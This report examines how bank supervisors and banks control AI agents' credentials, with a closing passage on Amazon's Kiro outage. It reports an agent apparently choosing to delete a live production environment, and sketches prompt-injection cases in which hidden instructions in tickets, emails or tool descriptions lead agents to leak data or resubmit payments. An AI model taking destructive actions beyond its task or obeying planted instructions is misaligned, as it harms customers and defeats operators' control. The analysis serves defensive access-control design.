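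There is a good case for the OCC's restraint. Precise rules quickly become outdated when technology changes this fast. DORA's six-monthly access reviews, for example, don't suit an agent that exists for twenty minutes. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to revise it as banks find new uses for SI, whereas a formal rule would take much longer to change. Small banks, which may use only a vendor's chatbot, also avoid having to build a compliance programme for autonomous agents.

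Supporters can add that examiners don't need new rules. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that although federal guidance stopped short of rules, examiners already have some tools for ensuring that AI systems operate safely. His argument is strongest for access control. The FFIEC already counts applications and service accounts as users, so an examiner who finds twenty agents sharing an administrator password can object on the same grounds as if twenty contractors were sharing it.

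The objection would now carry less weight, however, because the OCC and the FDIC have adopted new standards for supervisory criticism. These are meant to focus examiners on material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. That focus makes sense for a missing signature on an unread policy, but access control consists almost entirely of process and documentation, and a gap in it causes no loss until a person or program exploits it. Knight's lack of a procedure for a second check of the release was only a process concern until it contributed to the firm's losses.

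An examiner could still argue that an agent with unrestricted rights over a payments system is itself a material financial risk, and at a large bank the examiner would surely be right. That argument would be harder to make about an agent with slightly too many rights, or about an account that nobody has reviewed. Under the new standards, examiners may therefore have the weakest grounds for criticizing the faults that banks can correct most cheaply.

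The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. Newsroom America says feedback from banks and others will shape the OCC's regular updates to the framework. That feedback may cover some of what the promised request for information would collect, but a joint request would also draw on the experience of banks under the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

The argument that rules will become outdated is much stronger for testing and validation, where methods change with each generation of models, than for credentials. A regulator can require each agent to have its own identity and a named owner without predicting how AI will develop. New York's regulation is some evidence that this can work. The state adopted its definition of a privileged account in 2023, before banks had agents that change server settings, but the definition covers them.

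## Australia and Canada: what supervisors found in banks and which controls they name

Supervisors seldom publish what they see on inspections, so evidence of how banks control agents' access is scarcer than rules on how they should. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and most of its pension funds, published some evidence in a letter to all of them on 30 April 2026 (APRA, 2026). It came from a review in late 2025 of how selected large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees were using AI. APRA's Canadian counterpart, OSFI, published a bulletin in July that is less informative about what banks do but much more specific about how to control agents.

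### What APRA found

Every firm APRA reviewed was adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it in areas such as software engineering, loan applications and fraud prevention. APRA found that identity and access management had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". It did not describe the shortfall, but one likely example is an access system that opens an account only when HR records a new employee. An agent has no HR record, so staff would put it on an old service account or let it use a developer's login.

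APRA also found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining change and release controls. This can happen even if no agent has production credentials. If AI lets developers write three times as many patches, the same reviewers, testers and change manager have to deal with all of them, and the bank could have less control over what goes into production.

Another concern was staff using AI tools outside the firm's approved controls. Firms often relied mainly on written policy, or on detecting misuse afterwards, instead of technical restrictions. For example, a bank that doesn't want developers to connect coding agents to the payments database can forbid it in a policy, have a monitoring tool report any connection the next morning, or configure the database to refuse connections from developers' laptops. Only the last option would protect the data, because an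 agent can delete a table in a second.

Firms also relied on audits that tested samples at single points in time. An auditor might pick 25 releases from March and check that each had an approval and a test result. If an agent made the releases, a clean March sample is weak evidence about April, because agents' behavior varies between runs. APRA found that few firms monitored their AI continuously. Many internal audit and risk departments lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and AI-generated code.

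### How much the review can show

A supervisor can demand documents and question staff, so these findings deserve more trust than banks' own answers to a survey. They are also more worrying because the sample consists of large firms, which usually have the biggest security departments. If these firms haven't adapted their access systems to agents, smaller firms probably haven't either, though they may have fewer agents to control.

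APRA named no firms in its letter and gave no counts. It wrote that "many" firms lacked preventive controls and "few" had continuous monitoring, without saying how many firms it had examined. Its finding on access has no quantity at all, so it could describe every firm or only the general picture. The letter also doesn't show whether banks did better than insurers, how many agents held production credentials, or whether any of these weaknesses had led to a loss. It is therefore much better evidence that the weaknesses exist than of how common they are. APRA has good reason to withhold some of this detail, since naming a bank with weak access controls would help attackers.

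The findings are also about a year old. Banks may have improved their controls since then, but they have probably given agents more to do.

### What APRA expects and what it has done since

APRA expects firms to have strong privileged access management, controls over "agentic and autonomous workflows" and thorough security testing of AI-generated code. It also expects them to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, assign responsibility for each system from design to decommissioning, and involve people in high-risk decisions. Monitoring should be continuous and in proportion to how critical the use is. The letter doesn't explain how a bank should set up an agent's account, which leaves most of the design work to the bank.

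Lawyers at Clayton Utz consider these APRA's first published expectations specifically about AI for boards and executives. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, argue that the expectations go materially beyond the wording of APRA's existing standards. But the day it released the letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". Both can be true because the binding duties come from older standards on subjects such as information security, and in the letter APRA explains how it will apply those standards to AI. APRA also warns of stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage the risks.

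In June and July, APRA and ASIC, Australia's companies and markets regulator, held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations. Their summary, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), is mostly about attackers who use AI. One of its questions for boards is whether the bank has decided, before an incident, who may order a shutdown. If staff would first debate this during the incident, the regulators want the bank to treat it as a priority gap. The question also applies to a bank's own agents, because an agent that is deleting records could continue while staff decide who can stop it.

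In its corporate plan for 2026-27, APRA promised to question firms about AI more often and in more depth, and it expects them to be able to demonstrate readily how they manage the risks. APRA again threatens enforcement in the plan but cites no AI case, and its list of planned policy changes includes no AI standard. In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood (2026), *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). APRA will also model AI-driven disruption for the first time in its 2027 stress test, in which firms work through an imagined crisis (Recamara (2026), *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*). The test may show whether a bank could cope without its agents, but it is unlikely to reveal whether those agents share passwords. ASIC also plans to review banks' use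 of AI and its effects on customers (iTnews, *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*).

### The controls OSFI names

OSFI's bulletin lists the main risks of agents' access, including excessive rights, actions that are hard to trace, and "shared or inherited credentials that undermine accountability", and names controls for them, but it does not report what OSFI found in Canadian banks. The bulletin is mildly worded, but OSFI linked the controls to its more strongly worded *Technology and Cyber Risk Management* (2022), known as Guideline B-13, which mostly sets out what institutions "should" do. A bank could therefore ignore the bulletin's method for identifying agents and still have to explain to OSFI how it authenticates and monitors its service accounts.

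The bulletin links the access controls as a group to principles 5, 8 and 14 to 16. The table matches each control individually, based on the guideline's wording.

| Control for agents | Closest principle | What B-13 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unique non-human identity | 15, with 5 | Secure authentication and monitoring of service accounts; an inventory of technology assets |
| Just-in-time access with short-lived credentials | 15 | Least privilege; a secure vault for privileged credentials |
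| Allow-lists for tools | 15 | Allow and deny lists; access off by default where possible |
| Approval points | 8 | No one person who can develop, authorise, execute and move code |
| Activity logs | 16 | Central logs, complete enough for an investigation |
| Access recertification | 15 | Regular attestation of access, with no set interval |

Principle 14 is about finding weaknesses, so it applies to all six controls. A bank could follow it by having testers hide instructions in a payments ticket and see how far the agent goes in carrying them out.

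### How the controls work on the payments patch

A non-human identity is often a certificate, a small file that the bank's identity service issues to confirm the agent's identity. When the developer starts an agent on the payments ticket, the platform that runs it reports to the identity service which program it has started, on which machine and for whom. The service then issues a certificate for that run alone, which can name both the agent and the developer. The certificate is paired with a private key, a secret number kept on the machine. To log in to the code repository, the agent's software uses the key to sign a random challenge, and the repository checks the signature against the certificate. The key is never sent over the network, so another agent won't find it in a log or configuration file.

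This certificate identifies the agent but need not give it any rights. The agent's software requests those from a credential broker, a service that keeps the powerful passwords in a vault. The broker checks that the ticket is open and that this agent is working on it. It then creates a temporary account that can read, say, two tables of the test database for fifteen minutes, after which the database rejects any new login. The platform should pass the temporary password directly to the database tool and keep it out of the text the model reads. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in the ticket could get the model to print it.

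An agent's access can continue after its credential expires. Many databases check a password only at login, so a connection that the agent opens in the fourteenth minute can stay open for hours unless the broker also closes it. Short-lived credentials protect well against theft and forgotten rights, but they do little about a mistake in the middle of a task, because an agent can do a lot of damage in fifteen minutes. The bank has to limit that damage by keeping the agent's rights narrow.

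An allow-list restricts which requests the agent can make. OSFI suggests enforcing it with an application programming interface (API) gateway, a server that all the agent's requests to other programs have to pass through and that rejects any request not on the list. An allow-list is easier to write than a list of forbidden requests because it only has to cover what the task needs, not anticipate every harmful request. For the patch, it might allow reading the ticket, editing the working copy of the payments code and running the tests. One careless entry, such as permission to run any command, makes the rest of the list pointless. The bank also has to block network routes that bypass the gateway.

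OSFI also warns of tool chaining, in which an agent uses several tools one after another. Suppose one permitted tool reads customer records and another posts comments on tickets that an outside vendor can see. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that uses both can leak the records. A gateway that checks requests one at a time will miss this. A better one tracks what the agent has read and, once that includes customer data, blocks comments that outsiders can see for the rest of the run.

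At an approval point, the gateway holds a request until someone approves or rejects it. The approver should see the request itself, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The gateway can tie the approval to a checksum of the request, so that the approval becomes invalid if the agent later changes the package or the destination. The approver needs time to read the request. Under B-13's rule on segregation of duties, the approver also shouldn't be the developer who launched the agent.

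The gateway and the systems behind it should keep separate logs, with the same run number in every entry for a run, so an investigator can follow that run from the ticket to the database. If the database log shows a change under the agent's account but the gateway log has no matching request, the agent, or someone using its credentials, has bypassed the gateway.

OSFI mentions recertification together with the review of agents' activity. The two belong together because a manager can use activity logs to find rights the agent no longer needs.

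### When the agent changes and nobody files a request

These controls are much less useful if the agent has changed since the bank approved it. OSFI warns that an AI system's behaviour can change unintentionally after updates to its prompts, models, data sources, tools or outside services. Many of these updates don't change the agent's own code, and some happen outside the bank. Change management normally begins with a request, so it may miss updates that no one at the bank knows about.

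Model updates are the most familiar case. Vendors often offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest version, and under dated names that refer to fixed versions. A bank that uses the general name gets a new model whenever the vendor releases one. With a dated name, the bank keeps the same version until the vendor retires it, and has time to test the next one.

Tools usually come with a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when to use them, so a change to the description can change the agent's behaviour. For example, an outside company that runs a tool for looking up payment references at the clearing network might add a line to the description advising users to resubmit any payment without a reference. The agent may then start resubmitting payments, even though nothing on the bank's own systems has changed.

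Data sources are harder to control because they are supposed to change. An agent may consult the bank's internal wiki, where an engineer can correct a paragraph about retries at any time. Requiring a change request for every edit would be impractical, so the bank should put only the few pages that the agent treats as instructions under change management, and assume that anything else it reads could be wrong or hostile. The bank should also check or delete any notes an agent keeps from earlier runs, since otherwise the agent is in effect rewriting its own instructions.

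B-13 already contains much of a solution. Under principle 5, OSFI wants institutions to record each technology asset's configuration and to find and correct departures from an approved baseline. The bulletin adds that institutions can treat models, data, tools and agents as controlled assets. The baseline for the payments agent would list the model version, the permitted data sources, and checksums of the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. At the start of each run, the credential broker could compare the agent with this baseline and refuse to issue credentials if anything differed. A changed agent could not log in until a person had approved the new version, so the bank would no longer depend on somebody reporting the change.

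This comparison works only for changes the bank can see, so it won't detect a vendor altering a model on its own servers without changing the version name. The bank can also look for changes in behaviour, for example by giving the agent the same fifty old tickets every night on a test system and comparing the actions it attempts. That would probably reveal a model that had started to handle retries differently, but it could easily miss a rare fault. If the new model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, fifty runs have about a 5% chance of showing it, and the bank would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

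The bank therefore needs the vendor to tell it about changes it cannot see. APRA found limited evidence that firms' contracts dealt specifically with model updates, audit rights or incident notification. It expects firms to be able to understand material changes to a model for as long as they use the service. A large bank may be able to negotiate contract terms that allow this. A small bank that buys a standard product will probably have to accept the vendor's terms, but it can still limit what the agent's credentials allow.

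Nixon and colleagues conclude that traditional change management is no longer fit for purpose because it assumes a "stable artefact", which AI doesn't have. APRA is milder, calling existing practice "not sufficient" for AI, and OSFI's approach suggests that APRA is right. Testing, approval and rollback are as useful for a new prompt or model as for a new version of a payments service. The old process mainly lacks a way to detect changes that nobody requested, and banks can add one without replacing the rest.

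### The United Kingdom, Hong Kong and India

Supervisors in the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and India have also addressed AI, but the statements below are much more general than OSFI's bulletin. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority advised banks in 2024 to consider keeping a human in the loop when they first introduce generative AI for customers. In 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India recommended human oversight of autonomous AI systems, especially for riskier uses. British banks can use the ASD paper for advice on agents' credentials, although it comes from security agencies, not a financial supervisor.

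## How banks give agents access: BNY's digital employees and coding agents elsewhere

APRA named no firms in its letter, so most of the evidence on how particular banks give agents access comes from the banks and their suppliers. The best-documented case is BNY (Bank of New York Mellon), which looks after securities for other financial institutions and moves about $2.5 trillion a day. Since 2025 it has given some AI agents, which it calls "digital employees", their own accounts.

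The fullest account of BNY's digital employees is a case study Microsoft published in May 2026. Each digital employee has a login, an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Most combine several agents. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told reporters that the login and an email address let such a combination "operate as a human would", according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*.

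Microsoft sells BNY cloud computing and AI assistants, so it has an interest in BNY's use of AI looking successful. OpenAI (2025), another supplier, published its own case study, and Vince has since joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026). Forrester, the research firm that published *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, worked with the bank for months. These accounts are probably reliable about what BNY has built, because its managers describe it under their own names. They are weaker evidence of how well it works, since neither a supplier nor its customer has much reason to publicise a failure.

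### From two types of agent to about 140

BNY's AI department took three months to build the bank's first two types of digital employee, one to repair vulnerabilities in code and the other to validate payment instructions. Bousquette (2025) reported in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* that each type could have a few dozen copies, and that each copy worked within one team so that none had broad access to the company's information. Later that year, BNY wrote in *AI In the Next Phase* that it had more than 100 digital employees with "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors". If each copy has its own credentials, as this suggests, BNY has gone further than DORA's technical standard clearly requires.

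The number then levelled off. BNY had 134 digital employees in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026), and just over 140 in August. Meanwhile, its other AI tools multiplied. OpenAI counted more than 125 in production in December 2025, and PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported more than 400 in November. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but BNY seems to give out logins much more sparingly than it deploys AI tools.

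Most of the agents at BNY are therefore not digital employees. When OpenAI wrote its case study, about 20,000 BNY employees were building agents on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform. At first only the person who built an agent could use it, but certain teams can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. One agent, which summarises how staff use the bank's training courses, has what OpenAI calls "permission-aware access", which presumably means it shows each user only the information they are already allowed to see. That is a sensible rule for a tool without its own account.

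A new agent at BNY must pass sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and model risk evaluations before it starts work. OpenAI describes three of the bodies involved. A data use review board brings together specialists in cybersecurity, privacy, engineering and supplier relations. An AI release board reviews each project again before production, and a council of senior staff considers the novel or high-impact ones. BNY mostly extended its existing legal and compliance processes for this rather than creating new ones for AI.

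The sixteen steps apply to the agent, not to what it does afterwards. An agent that has passed them all may write hundreds of patches, any of which could break something. The boards may also get busier, because BNY is exploring a tool that records an employee's work and drafts the instructions for a new digital employee in about an hour. If proposals become that quick to write, the boards will get more than they can read, like the change manager in the payments example.

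### One code repair, from detection to approval

BNY's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told Bousquette how a digital engineer repairs code. Suppose a page where staff search for payments by customer name is open to SQL injection because it copies whatever they type straight into a database command.

1. The digital engineer logs in to the bank's systems with its own account and sees that the search page has a vulnerability.
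2. It writes new code that closes the hole.
3. It passes the code to its human manager for approval, within the same system.
4. The manager reads the code and approves it or sends it back.

Russell's description ends with the approval, but Morris (2025), in *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution*, writes that the agents implement the patch once a manager has approved it. That could mean merging the new code into the main copy or installing it on the live servers. BNY has not disclosed who deploys these patches.

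In the payments example, a tester, a change manager and a release engineer all stood between the code review and the live servers. A bank of BNY's size almost certainly has people in these jobs. If a digital engineer's patch goes through them like any other, the existing controls work much as before, and the agent is identified more clearly than most programmers. But if the manager's approval triggers the release, it replaces all three checks, and the agent's account could both write and release code. That is the sort of combination banks are supposed to avoid under DORA's technical standard.

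Repairing vulnerabilities is a good first job for an agent. Somebody has usually listed the flaw already, the fix is often short, and a tester can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. But a security patch can break unrelated features. A careless fix to the search page might reject every apostrophe because intruders use them in SQL injection, and staff could then be unable to find payments from anyone called O'Brien. Repeating the attack would not reveal this, so the manager or a tester needs to run ordinary searches too.

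Digital employees probably write only a small part of BNY's AI-written code. AI wrote more than 40% of the bank's code in the first quarter of 2026, according to American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer*. The bank had about 140 digital employees across all departments at the time. Assistants that developers run under their own logins presumably wrote much of the remaining AI-written code, so the bank's arrangements for agent identity may not cover most of the code AI writes there.

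### The payments results

The published results are about payments rather than code. BNY's payments staff used to correct thousands of errors a day by hand, such as missing country codes and malformed addresses. In spring 2025, they and the bank's engineers built a digital employee with one narrow task. It reads the address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to determine whether "York", for example, is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

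According to Microsoft, validations that took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. A second digital employee handles questions from clients about where their money is. It pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to check. Clients now get an answer the same day instead of waiting days.

These improvements are large, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they measure only speed. Judging whether the controls work requires the error rate, and neither Microsoft nor BNY has published how many wrong corrections the agent proposes or how many of those reviewers catch. A fall in open investigations could mean that fewer payments go wrong, or only that staff close cases faster.

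It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they do, the reviewer has only a few seconds to decide whether York is in England or Australia. Otherwise, the review is the slow part of the process, and the bank has a reason to shorten it. At 3,000 corrections a day, one reviewer working eight hours could spend less than ten seconds on each. Spending a minute on each would take 50 hours a day, which is enough work for about six reviewers.

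### How BNY's arrangement compares with the three controls

BNY does well on the first half of access control, knowing who did what, because its agents have their own logins and an examiner can question their supervisor. It also applies least privilege well by keeping each copy of an agent within one team and giving it a narrow task.

The agents' access rights are harder to judge. Russell told Bousquette that digital employees can directly use the same applications as human staff. The bank therefore doesn't have to build a special connection for every task, but those applications bundle rights to suit people. A payments clerk's account may let the clerk correct addresses, view client balances and cancel payments, all of which a clerk does in a week, while the address agent needs only to correct addresses. OpenAI reports that Eliza standardises permissions and security across the bank's AI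 tools, but such a platform can only control what passes through it. Once an agent has logged in to a payments application, its account's rights there determine what it can do.

The BNY agent that answers clients reads emails from outsiders and can open records in several systems. An attacker could email it a hidden instruction to include another client's transfers in the reply. The human manager who checks the draft might notice, but may not know which transfers belong to whom. It would be safer to let the agent open only the records of the client whose email it is answering. Other banks face this problem too. Barclays uses Anthropic's model Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026).

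BNY has not disclosed where it stores its agents' credentials or how often it reviews their access. New York's cybersecurity regulation sets a minimum, including yearly access reviews, because the group's main bank has a New York charter. An agent that installs software on live servers almost certainly has a privileged account under that regulation, but one that only proposes code may not. The rules for a BNY agent's password therefore depend partly on whether the agent deploys code, which BNY has not disclosed either.

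Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, told Forrester that every action of a digital employee is auditable and that "the rationale is logged". Logging the rationale goes beyond what DORA's technical standard spells out. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that brokerage regulators also want agents' decisions recorded. But an AI model writes the rationale for its own action, and such explanations can be wrong. If a hidden instruction in an email caused the agent to open the wrong account, the logged reason might be that the client had asked for it, so an investigator would still need the email.

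BNY has published a good deal about how it approves new agents, but almost nothing about how it approves changes to existing ones. Eliza lets staff choose between models from several suppliers and adds new ones as they come out, so an agent's model could change fairly often. It would be useful to know whether a change of model sends an agent back through some or all of the sixteen steps. Vince's shareholder letter in BNY's *Annual Report 2025* says the bank is "embedding controls into digital workflows", which is too general to check.

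### Whether the supervisor is an independent approver

Segregation of duties is the weakest part of the arrangement, at least as BNY has described it. The supervisor assigns the digital employee's tasks, reviews its output and, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, gives it a performance review. In the code repair, the person who approves the patch may therefore be the person who asked for it. That would violate both Singapore's "never alone" principle and DORA's rule on independent approval.

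When a team leader approves a patch written by an agent, the leader is the only person involved. Team leaders also assign programmers' work, check it and answer for the result, and banks accept this. But in that case two people have looked at the patch, and the programmer can object if the leader wants to skip a test.

Supervisors at BNY may also have an incentive to approve their agents' work. They watch a live dashboard that shows how much work each agent has processed, how long it took, what it missed and how often reviewers approved its output. The bank has not said whether it judges supervisors on these figures. If it does, rejecting a patch makes a supervisor's own numbers look worse. Even without such targets, supervisors may favor their agents. Sarthak Pattanaik, BNY's chief data and AI officer, told OpenAI that the human operator's role is to be "the trainer or the nurturer" of the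 digital employee, and people who have spent months training something usually want it to succeed.

In Microsoft's case study, reviewers were sending back some of the payments agent's responses. The agent's team concluded that the responses weren't wrong and that the reviewers were following old habits, so it responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining". That may well have been right, since rejecting correct work wastes time, but the team was judging rejections of its own agent's work. If reviewers learn that sending something back leads to a coaching session, they will send back less, including some of what they should. BNY could guard against this by having someone outside the team examine a sample of the rejected responses before anyone retrains the reviewers.

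The supervisor's review is still useful. She knows the agent's usual mistakes better than anyone else, so she is likely to be a good first reader of its code. But a bank should count her as an author of the code and have somebody else approve the release, preferably a person whose results don't depend on how many patches go out. The experiments on reviewers discussed later are relevant to how much this second reading catches.

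### Coding agents at Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank, MUFG and JPMorgan Chase

Other large US banks are also giving agents operational jobs, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, July 2026). These banks have published less than BNY about the accounts their agents use.

Goldman Sachs has rolled out Devin, an autonomous coding agent, to its engineering teams. By February 2026 it had also spent six months working with Anthropic's engineers on agents for trade accounting and vetting new clients, InvestmentNews reports. For a while it also let bankers and traders use advanced coding tools. *Goldman Sachs* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises press reports that traders used them to monitor clients' trading and model positions. As recently as July, the bank's chief information officer praised staff outside the technology department for building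 their own tools, which they then passed on to developers.

Goldman updated an internal policy in October and now largely reserves the tools for engineers and "strats", the quantitative developers who work between trading and technology. The bank cited productivity and risk management. Cornelißen finds this explanation thin and thinks the underlying problem has more to do with rules and training.

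A better argument for the policy than the one Goldman gave is that limiting who may instruct a coding agent keeps its work within change management. An engineer's code normally goes into a repository, where a colleague has to review it before release. A trader's home-made tool may run on his own computer, under his own login, on live client data, without any review. But engineers tend to have the accounts that can do the most damage to live systems, and the policy does nothing about an agent that uses an engineer's production rights. It only reduces the number of agents working outside the process. The July practice of handing finished tools to developers also had an advantage, because it put a second person between the builder and the release.

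Deutsche Bank takes a different approach. PYMNTS reports that it gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit to the repository. Because developers can't blame the assistant, it matters less whether the log distinguishes its actions from theirs. This works well for code, because a person has to commit it and can read it first. It would work much less well for commands on a live server, where there is no commit and the developer may learn of a deletion only afterwards, when holding them responsible won't restore the data.

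MUFG, the Japanese banking group, built its own alternative to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A bank that runs its own tool can decide what the tool logs and which systems it can reach without negotiating with a vendor, but the bank still has to decide whose login the tool uses.

Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, told Bousquette in June 2025 that how much access to give an agent was an open question the bank would have to settle case by case.

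| Bank | What the agents do | Whose credentials they use | Can they release to production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY | Repair code, correct payments, draft replies to clients | Their own | Unclear; a manager approves code first |
| Goldman Sachs | Write code; trade accounting and client vetting in development in early 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Deutsche Bank | Help developers write code | Probably the developer's, since the developer commits the code | Not disclosed |
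| MUFG | Write code, through an in-house tool | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| JPMorgan Chase | More autonomous assistants planned in 2025 | Undecided in 2025 | Not disclosed |

Banks have good reason to keep some of these details private, because a description of where an agent's password is stored would help a thief. The information in the last column is less sensitive. A statement that a person releases every change a bank's agents write would reassure clients and give an attacker little help. No bank in the table has clearly made such a statement. That may be only because nobody has asked, or because the answer varies from one system to another.

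### Employee or software account

BNY's term "digital employee" has practical consequences because banks manage staff and software through different departments with different rules. Bousquette found that other banks were not necessarily following BNY in giving their agents full logins. Waldron thought "digital employee" was only a helpful way for business staff to picture agents. In his view, agents are fundamentally different from both employees and traditional software, so they may need their own form of access management.

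The case for treating agents as employees is mostly administrative. Giving an agent an employee number is an easy way to fit it into the process that already opens and closes staff accounts, which would make up part of the shortfall that APRA found. BNY's personnel staff are also developing a "Digital Employee Agency" to decide whether a job needs a person, a contractor or an agent, and to handle each agent's arrival, scorecards and departure. A departure procedure at least makes someone responsible for having the agent's access rights removed.

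Treating an agent as staff can also subject it to stricter rules. DORA's technical standard and Singapore's "never alone" principle leave gaps in their coverage of software, which a bank would close if it actually applied its staff rules to agents.

An employee's account includes much that an agent doesn't need. New staff typically get a mailbox, the internal website, shared folders and a place on mailing lists by default, because people can hardly work without them. BNY had a good reason to want email for its agents, since it would let them contact their managers about problems they couldn't solve. But anyone who can email an agent can try to give it instructions. The bank could keep the benefit and avoid most of the danger by letting the agent receive mail only from its supervisor.

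When banks control staff accounts, they also rely on some assumptions about people that do not hold for agents. Security software may flag a clerk who logs in at three in the morning or opens 5,000 records in an hour, but both may be normal for an agent that works around the clock. A clerk who sees that she can open the chief executive's pay file usually leaves it alone, because she knows she shouldn't open it and might lose her job. This is partly why banks have long tolerated staff having slightly more access than they need, but the same reasoning does not apply to agents.

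With service accounts, by contrast, a bank can keep rights narrow, forbid interactive sessions and replace keys every few hours, but banks are notorious for forgetting about these accounts.

Banks have previously used robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows a script to click and type through the same screens as an employee. An RPA bot falls between an employee and an ordinary program, because it logs in as a clerk would but follows fixed steps. BNY used these bots for payment corrections before it had agents. Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in the bank's operations, told Microsoft that staff had to script the bots step by step through every screen, and that the scripts kept failing on the bank's mixture of mainframes and web pages. She said maintaining the bots took so much effort that "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

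Her complaint is about upkeep, and she did not describe how the bank managed the bots' passwords, so it is not direct evidence on access control. It does help explain what changes when an agent replaces a bot. If a button has moved, a bot will often stop, and somebody has to repair the script. This is expensive but fairly safe. An agent can look for the button or find another way to finish the task, which makes it cheaper to maintain. But the script also limited what the bot did with its account, and a bank that gives the same account to an agent without adding other controls loses this limit.

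For most banks, it makes sense to register an agent as they would an employee but grant it permissions as they would software. The agent would have a directory entry, a named supervisor and an end date, but it would start with no access rights and get only those its task requires. BNY's address agent is already close to this, since its task is narrow and a person reviews the result.

The employee comparison is least helpful when an agent is replaced. When a clerk leaves, her successor often gets a copy of her access rights, which is how unnecessary rights get passed on. BNY plans to retire a digital employee when a better version is available. The new version may have the same name, supervisor and place in the organisation chart, but it could behave quite differently, so it should have to qualify for access from scratch.

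## Two incidents outside banking: Amazon's Kiro outage and the PocketOS deletion

Banks seldom publicise their failures, so some of the best-known cases of AI agents damaging production systems come from technology companies. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a live system it was supposed to change. In April 2026 another agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Both incidents depended on what the agent's credentials allowed, so we can work out what a bank's controls would have done.

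### Thirteen hours without cost reports

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing and storage. Customers use its Cost Explorer service to see what they are spending. Kiro is a coding agent that AWS sells and also uses itself.

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

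Employees told the newspaper about another outage involving a different coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem by itself, and described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named bundle of access rights), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. AWS told the trade magazine CRN that the region was one of its two in mainland China and that AI's involvement was a coincidence (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

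In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later said that the second event took place elsewhere within Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. So Amazon apparently doesn't dispute that the event happened, only that it affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December outage are also closer than their tone suggests, because both sides agree that the engineer's access rights were too wide. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two sides disagree about whether to call AI the cause. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief"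 but didn't say how long it lasted.

Amazon is right that the role would have let a person do the same damage. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why Kiro attempted it. An engineer would probably hesitate before deleting the environment that a live service runs on, and a conventional script would delete it only if a programmer had written that step. If the employees are right, Kiro chose on its own to delete the environment.

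AWS told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro to act without asking. Amazon has not said which. A bank would want to know, because retraining the person who approved a mistake would not fix a setting that removes the approval step.

### Peer review, and the outages in March

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained staff. This looks like segregation of duties, but Amazon has not published how the review works. A colleague may only approve an engineer's request to log in, after which the agent could do anything the role allows until the session ends. Or a colleague may review each change before it takes effect, in which case another person would have seen the deletion before it happened.

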